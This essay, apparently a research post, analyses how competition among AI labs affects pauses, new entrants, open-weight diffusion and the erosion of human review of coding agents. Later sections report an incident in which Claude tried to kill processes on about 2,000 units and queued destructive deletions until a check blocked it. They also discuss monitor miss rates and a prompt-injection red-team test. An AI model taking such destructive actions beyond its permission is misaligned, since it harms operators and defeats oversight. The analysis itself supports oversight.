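OpenAI's pauses are better evidence, because it had a strong rival at the time. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. A lab in the 40%/90% game would also stop because of what its own models had done, whatever its rivals were doing. But each pause followed a public embarrassment, and OpenAI also had lawsuits, regulators and its own security to think about. It may have paused to avoid losses of its own, in which case it would have been less careful about dangers that fell mainly on others. The pauses were also narrower than the headlines suggest. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI described them in November as temporary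 halts to the training of individual systems.

The six-week delay at Anthropic is the most informative case. Amodei pointed out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is half of a three-month lead. No incident forced the decision, and no rival had agreed to do the same. But outsiders cannot easily tell what the company gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining its latest models and now needed its computers for later stages of training, as it would have anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on such a public pretence. Moving more than 100 people to other work is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. OpenAI had also slowed down earlier that autumn, which may have meant that Anthropic lost less ground by waiting. If so, the delay looks like the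 reciprocity we would expect in a stag hunt.

What outside evaluators might reveal matters more than what they cost. Amodei promised them desks, badges, company computers and the right to publish their conclusions without editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not delete findings just because they were unfavourable. By November it had started working with evaluators. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* praises the commitment but argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. If that is right, competition is limiting the monitoring that would let rivals trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing breaks down when companies can hide their progress for too long. The hidden research is also what a company most wants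 to keep from its competitors.

OpenAI did disclose some information of this kind. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal scores for *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. On a logarithmic scale, the scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki admits that the scores show competitors more clearly where the company stands, but he considers shared safety measures more urgent. He wants developers to agree not to go below certain scores until they have better ways to monitor their models. He expects further major capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, but he set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Microsoft's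 AI chief objected that different labs' scores are not directly comparable.

### What the record supports

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is the clearest case of competition lowering a safety standard. The company gave its rivals as the reason. It is uncertain whether Anthropic would have kept the standard if its rivals had matched it, because the conditions in the policy's appendix have not yet been tested. Its later calls for common rules make it more plausible that it would have, but a leading company can also benefit from rules that slow everyone down.

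The companies' behaviour in the following months fits the idea of a race to the bottom less well. OpenAI stopped some of its training and delayed a release, and Anthropic put off its next model, although no common rule required either company to do so. "Pacing the Frontier" had warned that competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down alone. That warning was too strong for delays of weeks, but it may still be right about delays of a year or more, which none of the companies has tried. So far, competition has weakened the companies' promises more than it has stopped them from pausing briefly when they are worried or ahead of their rivals.

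Most of this evidence comes from the two companies that talk most about safety, but a race to the bottom needs only one competitor that is willing to lower its safety standards and strong enough to make the others follow. Musk endorsed pacing but announced no delay at xAI, which had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and development.

Anthropic's plan to resume pretraining in January 2027 offers another test of whether there is a race to the bottom. Amodei said that the next generation of models would need a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had in November. Suppose a rival launches a much stronger model before January. If Anthropic resumed on time without meeting its new standard, and gave the rival as its reason, that would be strong evidence of a race to the bottom. If it waited until it met the standard, even if that meant losing its lead, that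 would be the best evidence so far against one.

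## How to measure how fast new competitors arrive

How much a company loses by waiting six weeks depends on which competitors are behind it and how far behind they are. If only two or three could take its place, the companies might all agree to wait. But if a new company reaches the same level every year, any agreement will eventually leave out a serious competitor, and the race can start again. To judge whether this will happen, we need to know how fast capabilities spread and whether the developers who acquire them can then threaten the leaders.

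### How capabilities spread

Better algorithms and training data keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given capability. This makes entry cheaper, but some of these improvements help leaders more than newcomers with few chips, because the gains grow with the training budget. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at a small training budget and 26 times as efficient at a budget thirty times larger.

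Chips are also becoming cheaper and more plentiful. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance a dollar buys has grown 49% a year since 2023, and the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Newcomers can rent chips through the cloud instead of buying them.

Newcomers can learn what works from published research instead of finding out for themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Knowing that something is possible also helps. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other labs built their own within months. Leaders have responded by publishing less. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed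 almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

They thought that such secrets were by then spreading mainly through staff who changed employers. But researchers move in both directions, and the leaders can pay more. Early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at the Chinese company DeepSeek, even after Epoch AI adjusts for purchasing power.

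Open-weight models let a newcomer skip most of the training. After releasing the weights, the developer cannot take them back, and anyone who has them can remove the safeguards.

*Distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets developers copy part of a closed model too. Google complained that somebody had prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to extract its methods, according to Fast Company Middle East. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (fragments of text) from Claude, and about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model. But smaller models retain less of the original's ability. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored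 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a lab come close to the leaders' broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. A leader can prevent distillation by not releasing its best model, so a company that delays a release out of caution also slows its imitators.

Theft is the hardest channel to measure. Someone who steals a leading model's weights gets its full capability at once, without paying to develop it. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among the possible thieves. A successful theft could immediately make any estimate based on falling costs irrelevant.

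### The cost of using a capability and the cost of developing it

The best-known figure for how quickly AI is getting cheaper measures the cost of using it. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five benchmarks over time. In January 2025, scoring 75% on an exam in PhD-level science with one of OpenAI's models cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

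A lower price per question doesn't show that more companies can build the model, and in this example the same company made both the cheaper model and the expensive one. The price of a new capability also falls much faster at first (75-fold a year) than two years later (4.7-fold). Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition removes it. If so, new competitors cause part of the fall, but we can't infer from it how much they spent to develop the capability.

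To measure how fast new competitors arrive, we need to know the cost of development and how fast it falls. Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to develop today and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. After two years it will cost about $111 million, which a large company could afford, and after four years about $12 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

The factor of three is only illustrative, but it is close to several estimates of how fast algorithms improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three. Epoch AI's older estimate is that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement a year. In 2025, Amodei guessed about fourfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, estimated about threefold a year after removing the effects of competition and falling hardware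 prices. Pilz and colleagues give two examples of total training costs that fell at similar rates. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost fourfold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

More recent estimates are higher and much less certain. In early 2026, Epoch AI's best guess was that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Each dollar also buys 49% more computing performance every year, so the dollar cost would fall about 15-fold a year, or threefold at the bottom of that range.

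| Yearly fall in cost | Cost today | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $1 billion | $111 million | $12 million |
| 15-fold | $1 billion | $4.4 million | $20,000 |

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of AI capability falls. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it finds a 16-fold or 60-fold fall per year, depending on how the results are averaged. It forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

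A system that costs a billion dollars to build today will probably still cost more than $20,000 in four years. The estimates rely on few models and on benchmarks that developers can train for. They also cover only training compute, which is one part of the cost of development. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, according to Epoch AI. A newcomer also has to pay for failed experiments, staff and data. Still, the lower row of the table is a warning that a barrier consisting only of training costs could disappear within a few years.

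### How far behind the open-weight models are

Another way to measure entry is to look at what newcomers have built rather than at the costs. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. It combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest score and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time between the two dates.

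This test is lenient, because the open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of the simulations Epoch uses to represent uncertainty. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag is six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
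|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Finding and exploiting security flaws | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

The middle row comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave models 70 security tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the tasks as a closed model from February, and about as well on the networks as one from November 2025. The bottom row, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

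The true lag is probably longer than four months. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more to public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Public comparisons also can't include models that the leading companies have not released.

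Axios reported in July 2026 that American labs and policymakers feared a slowdown because open-weight models from China were closing the gap. Measurements only partly support the claim that the gap is closing. AISI found that the lag in cyber capability was 6 to 10 months in 2025 and had since narrowed. But Epoch found that the lag in general capability, which averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, had since grown slightly.

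All these figures are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes such gaps from the time a follower will take to reach today's frontier. A company considering a pause needs to know the latter. Suppose the leaders stopped and the best follower was 8 points behind. If it kept advancing at 14 points a year, it would catch up in about seven months. If it advanced only half as fast because it had no new models to imitate, it would take about fourteen months.

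### What DeepSeek's arrival changed

DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Epoch AI's rough estimates also suggest that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much computing power to train it.

The clearest response to DeepSeek came from other Chinese companies. Baidu had been committed to closed models, but it published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and gave DeepSeek as one of its reasons. Several others also published weights. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. The timing is consistent with a response to DeepSeek but doesn't prove it was one. Meta, which had been the best-known American advocate of open weights, moved towards closed releases.

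So an entrant can quickly change how established companies release their models. The evidence that DeepSeek made them less careful is weaker, since none of these decisions was about how much testing to do. But a company that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its users or withdraw it, so competing on openness can reduce safety even if every company tests as thoroughly as before.

DeepSeek did not take the lead. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas more recent Chinese models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. When DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, AISI found it comparable to a closed model from five months earlier on the security tasks, and further behind on the simulated networks. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used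 about 2.4 times as much computing power to train V4-Pro as R1. Frontier training compute has been growing fivefold a year, or about 7.5-fold over the 15 months between the two models.

### Why falling costs also help the leaders

Pilz and colleagues explain how capabilities can spread quickly while the leaders keep their lead. When computing power becomes more productive, more developers can afford a given level of performance (the *access effect*), and every developer, including the leader, gets better performance for the same money (the *performance effect*).

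Suppose a leader spends $1 billion a year on training, a newcomer spends $100 million, and each dollar achieves three times as much every year. After just over two years, the newcomer can build what the leader had at the start, still for $100 million. By then, the leader can build for $1 billion what would originally have cost $10 billion. If the leader's spending has also grown 3.5-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for frontier training costs, it is now spending almost $14 billion, or almost 140 times as much as the newcomer, up from ten times. Extra computing power brings diminishing returns, so the leader's model isn't 140 times better. But the newcomer can now build a model as dangerous as the leader's original one without having come any closer to the lead.

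The argument depends on further progress being valuable. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times more computing power gains almost nothing at that task. When performance has a ceiling like this, followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders may still keep their customers if switching is inconvenient, and that in some kinds of competition, such as trading shares, a slight advantage over a rival can be very valuable. AI research seems far from any ceiling.

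### Entering at the frontier and entering below it

A newcomer at the frontier directly restarts a race. It can win the customers or the strategic advantage that the leaders hoped for, so they have to account for its speed. In Gan's model, each additional lab raises the risk in this way, and in *Racing to the Precipice* the leader can be only as cautious about safety as its lead over the nearest rival allows.

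Musk's xAI, for example, scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index with Grok 4 in July 2025, about level with the 147.3 of OpenAI's o3 from that April. xAI got there more through spending than through diffusion. Epoch's speculative estimate of the computing power used to train Grok 4 is 125 times its estimate for DeepSeek's R1.

A newcomer below the frontier can spread dangerous capabilities without threatening to overtake the leaders, because attackers only need a model good enough to get past their target's defences. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

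Defenders can use the lag to prepare, because they may have access to stronger closed models first. If only the leaders paused, this head start would shrink, since the followers would keep advancing. The head start also helps less where attack is easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one designed.

Newcomers below the frontier can also keep the leaders racing each other. Epoch AI argues that a company would struggle to keep its market advantage with a fixed level of capability, because open models that run on consumer hardware match that level within a year. Open models are often cheap, too. On security tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated 28 cents for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The newsletter Interconnects predicts that open models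 will remain in "a state of perpetual catch-up" as closed models make more valuable tasks possible, but even then a leader would have to keep improving its models to stay ahead.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because the leading companies' own models are also getting cheaper for the same performance. A leader that paused research on stronger models could still compete on price for a while by making its existing ones cheaper to run. Competition from open models therefore probably allows a pause of a few months but makes a pause of several years expensive.

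### What would happen if everyone shared everything

Although diffusion can bring in new competitors, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* shows that complete and immediate sharing would ease the race among the labs. If every lab published each discovery about AI capabilities as soon as it made it, they would all work from the same frontier. No lab could get ahead of the others, and research would no longer improve its chance of winning the prize.

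Sharing would also stop each lab from ignoring two thirds of the danger it creates. With a shared frontier, one lab's research moves all three labs forward a third as far as if all three had done the same amount. The time saved and the danger added are both a third as large, so each lab weighs them in the same ratio as it would under a common rule, and the labs slow down to the pace that rule would set.

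Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this. First, labs publish after a delay, which gives them a head start. In his contest formula, a four-month head start would multiply a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.35, compared with 2.5 for a full year. Second, labs keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Third, published findings reach foreign rivals, whom his model leaves out.

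Today's open-weight releases are even further from the ideal, because they mostly come from followers. A follower's openness does nothing to stop the leaders from competing with each other if they keep their own discoveries private. Developers who publish weights also may not publish the data and methods behind them. Even complete sharing would help only with the race between labs, since it would also give dangerous capabilities to everyone else.

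### What may close entry, and how to tell

Entering the frontier is getting more expensive, even as older capabilities get cheaper. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

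American export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to China, make it harder for Chinese companies to close this gap. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. The head of Zhipu, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. But Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and may eventually produce enough of their own. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, but it was unsure what would happen after that. Export controls also don't stop a rich newcomer from entering the market in a country where it can buy the chips, as xAI could.

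The third barrier is AI that speeds up its owner's research. A leader can use a model before anyone else can, and can run more copies because it has more chips. In April, Epoch described these gains as noticeable but not yet decisive. Amodei's account of the acceleration since the summer suggests they have grown. But once a developer releases a model, its competitors can use it for their own research, so the advantage is greatest for models that stay inside the company.

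To judge whether new competitors are overcoming the barriers to entry, we should measure how far they lag behind the leaders in capability as well as in months. Before reasoning models, Epoch's index rose by about 6 points a year, so a three-month lag meant a gap of 1.5 points. At 14 points a year, the same lag means a gap of 3.5 points. The capability gap can therefore grow while the lag in months stays constant, especially if AI is speeding up the leaders' research. The comparison should use private tests where possible.

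Researchers could also watch what followers do when the leaders hold back. If Chinese and open-weight developers slow down during Anthropic's delay, they probably depend on copying, and a pause by the leaders would last longer than the four-month lag implies. If they keep up their pace, they can advance without help. Six weeks may be too short to show a difference, because new models take months to train, but a longer pause would be a good test.

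The strongest sign that the barriers to entry have failed would be a newcomer that reached the frontier with a tenth of the leaders' computing power and stayed there through the next generation of models. DeepSeek came close in January 2025 but then fell behind again. xAI reached the frontier by spending heavily, so the evidence so far indicates that a few very rich newcomers can get there, while many more can reach the level just below.

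## How competition moves to new technologies and new margins

Even if no newcomer reached the frontier, the companies already there could start racing again. A limit on one way of getting ahead leaves others open, and rivals will try them as long as they benefit from being ahead. This happened after two twentieth-century arms-control agreements, although both still achieved something.

### From battleships to cruisers

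After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading for an expensive race in battleships. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It fixed the relative sizes of their battleship fleets and suspended most new battleship building for ten years. It also limited cruisers, the smaller and faster ships that scouted for the fleet and guarded trade routes, to 10,000 tons each, but it did not limit their number (Naval History and Heritage Command, *Washington Naval Treaty*). *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) traces this gap to a dispute over submarines. France insisted on 90,000 tons of them, so Britain refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers it needed to defend against them.

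The navies soon turned to cruisers. In 1923 Japan began building four of 10,000 tons, and the British naval staff recommended seventeen. The US Navy's General Board asked for sixteen, and Congress authorised eight in 1924. According to *Treaty Cruiser*, a GlobalSecurity article, 10,000 tons became the minimum for new designs as well as the maximum. Designers then competed on what they could fit into that weight. The Americans wanted bigger guns, more speed and enough fuel to cross the Pacific, so they saved weight on armour.

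The treaty was only partly responsible. The US Navy was planning ten 10,000-ton cruisers in 1920, before the conference met, and Britain had already designed some of nearly that size. But with battleship building suspended, cruisers became more important, and a ban on new fortifications in the western Pacific gave the Americans another reason to want long-range ships.

According to *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference*, the 1927 Geneva conference failed to stop the race in smaller ships mainly because the United States could not get concessions from Britain on cruisers. The London treaty of 1930 did limit cruisers, but by then the next competition was already beginning. Fanning thinks the diplomats in London virtually ignored aircraft carriers, which proved to be the most important ships of the next war.

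Even so, the Washington treaty ended the race in the largest warships and eased the rivalry between the United States and Japan for some years. A 10,000-ton cruiser weighed less than a third as much as the largest new battleship the treaty allowed, so the new race in cruisers was smaller.

### From missiles to warheads

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I agreements. One of them froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years, at 2,348 for the Soviet Union and 1,710 for the United States. It did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and the United States had already developed *MIRVs*, warheads that travel on the same missile but hit different targets.

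In 1969 Gerard Smith, who ran the US arms control agency, warned that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, argues that President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted the race to continue in those channels because they expected to win it. Kissinger's office wrote in its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) that the SALT agreement "does not affect the things we are doing (MIRV)". The office expected MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile, to raise the number of warheads on America's Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to about 2,100 without new launchers.

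The advantage did not last. In 1973 Kissinger told a colleague that, without limits on Soviet MIRVs, "we are going to have an unbelievable strategic problem". The Soviet Union began to deploy its own MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Before the freeze it had been adding about 200 land-based missiles a year, according to FAS's *SALT 1*.

The new competition was also more dangerous, because MIRVs give an advantage to whoever strikes first. Suppose each side has 100 missiles, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires all 100 destroys only 50. With ten warheads per missile, it can destroy all 100 by firing 20.

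The United States had begun testing MIRVs in 1968, before the talks opened, so the freeze did not cause this shift. Negotiators left out of the limit a weapon that one side already meant to build. In 1970 the Americans, whose tests were well advanced, proposed banning the testing and deployment of MIRVs but not their production. The Soviets, who had not yet tested any, proposed banning production and deployment but not testing. Kissinger's office blamed the Soviets for the failure to agree on a ban, but Kieninger argues that Kissinger had left production out of the American proposal to make sure the Soviets would refuse it.

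The freeze still had some value. Without it, the Soviet Union could have increased both the number of missiles and the number of warheads on each. *SALT Treaties*, by Garthoff, a member of the American delegation, gives more credit to the treaty on missile defences signed at the same time, which prevented a costly race to build them. He also credits the talks with protecting the satellites each side used to check on the other, and with preparing the way for the arms reductions of the 1990s. In 1974 the two governments agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 launchers with MIRVs, but then could not agree on what to do about a new Soviet bomber and American cruise missiles.

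In both cases, the rivals moved to something they were already developing and had resisted giving up in the negotiations. This pattern makes the next move easier to predict.

### Six things AI developers can compete on

AI developers can compete on at least six margins, and most proposed limits cover only one or two of them.

When a company trains models faster, safety researchers have less time to study each one before the next arrives. xAI, for example, raised $20 billion to speed up its development.

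Companies can also spend less time on testing, which outsiders rarely notice. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may be true, but the company could have used the time saved to test more thoroughly.

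If a company uses a model internally before releasing it, outsiders cannot find its faults, and the company may come to depend on the model before finishing its own tests. Serious accidents can happen at this stage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of running software. Claude had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips, but an automatic check stopped it.

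That check belongs to *auto mode*, which changes what an AI agent may do without a person's permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve each command and file change. When auto mode launched in March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* pointed out that with so many approvals "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". In August the company made auto mode the default for most subscribers, so another AI system reviews risky actions instead of the user. OpenAI's rival product, Codex, has a similar mode. Users of either mode no longer review each action themselves.

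Competition on price threatens any safeguard that uses computing power. Auto mode's check adds a small cost to each action it reviews. Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the check in August 2026, so they no longer save money by avoiding it. But Anthropic still has to pay for it, and a rival with a cheaper check, or none, could charge less.

Civilian rules can easily leave out military use, as the EU's AI Act does by exempting systems used exclusively for military purposes. In military AI, competition can lead companies to stop refusing to supply certain uses, and it can take away the time officers have to question a recommendation before they use force. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, referred to the global competition for AI leadership when they explained the change.

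### Why human approval becomes more expensive

Suppose an agent takes 10 minutes to do a task and a person then takes 5 minutes to check it. Dropping the check cuts the time per task from 15 minutes to 10, which makes the work 1.5 times as fast. If a better agent does the same task in 1 minute, dropping the check cuts the time from 6 minutes to 1, which makes the work 6 times as fast.

In general, if the agent takes *a* minutes and the check takes *h*, dropping the check multiplies the speed by 1 + *h*/*a*.

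| Agent's time per task | With a 5-minute check | Without it | Gain in speed from dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.5 times |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 times |
| 1 minute | 6 minutes | 1 minute | 6 times |
| 6 seconds | 5.1 minutes | 6 seconds | 51 times |

A manager in this example may value the check exactly as much as before, but keeping it used to mean giving up a third of the possible output and now means giving up five-sixths. The pressure to remove oversight therefore grows as the agents improve, even if nobody's values change.

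The agent can start its next task while the person checks the last one, so a 5-minute check doesn't reduce the output of an agent that takes 10 minutes per task. But an agent that takes 1 minute finishes five tasks in the time it takes to check one, so dropping the check still multiplies output by five. The company could hire five reviewers for each agent, but then a rival without reviewers would have much lower costs.

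Software teams already face this problem. Boonstra (2026) reports in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* that the bottleneck at Google's Office of the CTO has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. The consultancy SEP cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which review time rose by 441% and 31% more code changes went through without review. These figures are second-hand, so they are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

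Anthropic found that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Those customers may have been more productive anyway, but if skipping approvals explained the whole difference, *h*/*a* would be 0.25, and approvals would have taken a fifth of the total time. If the agent were four times as fast and approvals took just as long, the gain from skipping them would be 100%.

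People also check less carefully when they have more to check. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its automatic check is better. Still, if users now approve requests by reflex, much of the oversight has been lost even though their approval is still required.

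### Cheaper ways to keep some oversight

A company could check only a sample. If a person checks one task in ten, a 1-minute agent averages 1.5 minutes per task including checks, so dropping the remaining checks makes the work only 1.5 times as fast. But if the agent becomes ten times faster again, the company has to check only one task in a hundred to keep the gain from dropping checks that small. Sampling is also better at finding repeated mistakes than preventing single disasters. If an agent makes the same mistake in 20 tasks, a one-in-ten sample has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If it takes an irreversible action once, there is a 90% chance that nobody checks it, and a check after the fact may be too late.

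Another possibility is to check only risky actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent may freely read files and edit those in its own project, while most other actions go to an automatic check. This works if risky actions are classified correctly, but users have a reason to classify more actions as safe. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules to let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, though auto mode ignores the broadest ones. The share of risky actions will also grow if companies give better agents more important work.

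People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work. Some of the users who rejected plans may have just wanted something else, but they were reading the plans. An agent can still depart from a plan after a user approves it.

Letting AI do the checking avoids the delay, and AI can check better than people do in practice. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Companies can also compete on the quality of such checks. Anthropic paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to try to hijack coding agents with hidden instructions. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model in the corresponding mode of Codex. OpenAI has since updated that mode.

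The automatic check did less well on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, missing 17% of them. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic admits that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who reviews every action carefully. If an agent works ten times as fast and the check misses the same share of dangerous actions, ten times as many dangerous actions get through each day.

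Developers can also make an automatic check more lenient without customers noticing. Anthropic's first filter missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of missed cases to 17%. Anthropic published this trade-off, but a company losing customers to a less intrusive rival could move further in the same direction without saying so.

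Finally, the law could make the operator liable for the damage an agent causes. Suppose a 5-minute check costs $5 in wages and prevents a one-in-a-thousand chance of $10,000 in damage, so it saves $10 on average. Suppose also that the agent waits during the check and each finished task is worth $2. An agent that takes 10 minutes per task loses half a task, or $1, so the check costs $6 in total and is worth keeping. An agent that takes 1 minute per task loses five tasks, or $10, so the check costs $15 and a liable operator will drop it.

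For ordinary damage, that may be the right decision, because the operator pays compensation and society gets the extra work. Liability fails when the damage is more than the operator could pay, or when nobody can trace it to the missing check. It can also encourage a company to keep a person who approves everything, just to have somebody to blame.

### How to examine a proposed limit

Anyone assessing a proposed limit should first identify exactly what it restricts. For instance, a rule about testing before release restricts when customers can get a model, but not when the company can start using it internally.

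The next step is to list the closest substitutes that the limit does not cover. The naval and missile cases suggest looking at what the parties are already developing and what they refuse to discuss. The step after that is to estimate how much of the lost advantage a competitor could recover by switching to those substitutes. The estimate will usually be rough, but it can still show whether the limit is mostly symbolic.

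| Limit | What it binds | A near substitute | Possible gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I launcher freeze | Number of missile launchers | More warheads on each missile | Minuteman warheads rise from about 1,100 to 2,100 |
| Three months of testing before release | Date of release | Using the model for internal research | Six months of progress in three, if the model doubles research speed |
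| Human approval of every task | Whether a person approves | Approving without reading | Work 5.5 times as fast, if a 1-minute task gets a 5-second click instead of a 5-minute check |
| Pachocki's floor on perplexity | How well a model predicts text | Further training in reasoning | Unknown, but perhaps large |

The bottom row refers to the proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that developers should not go below certain perplexity scores for now. Training a model to reason through problems can make it much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Epoch AI's capability index has risen more than twice as fast since reasoning models appeared than before. Reasoning training may not explain the whole difference, but the gap is large enough that a limit on perplexity alone would leave developers a lot of room to compete.

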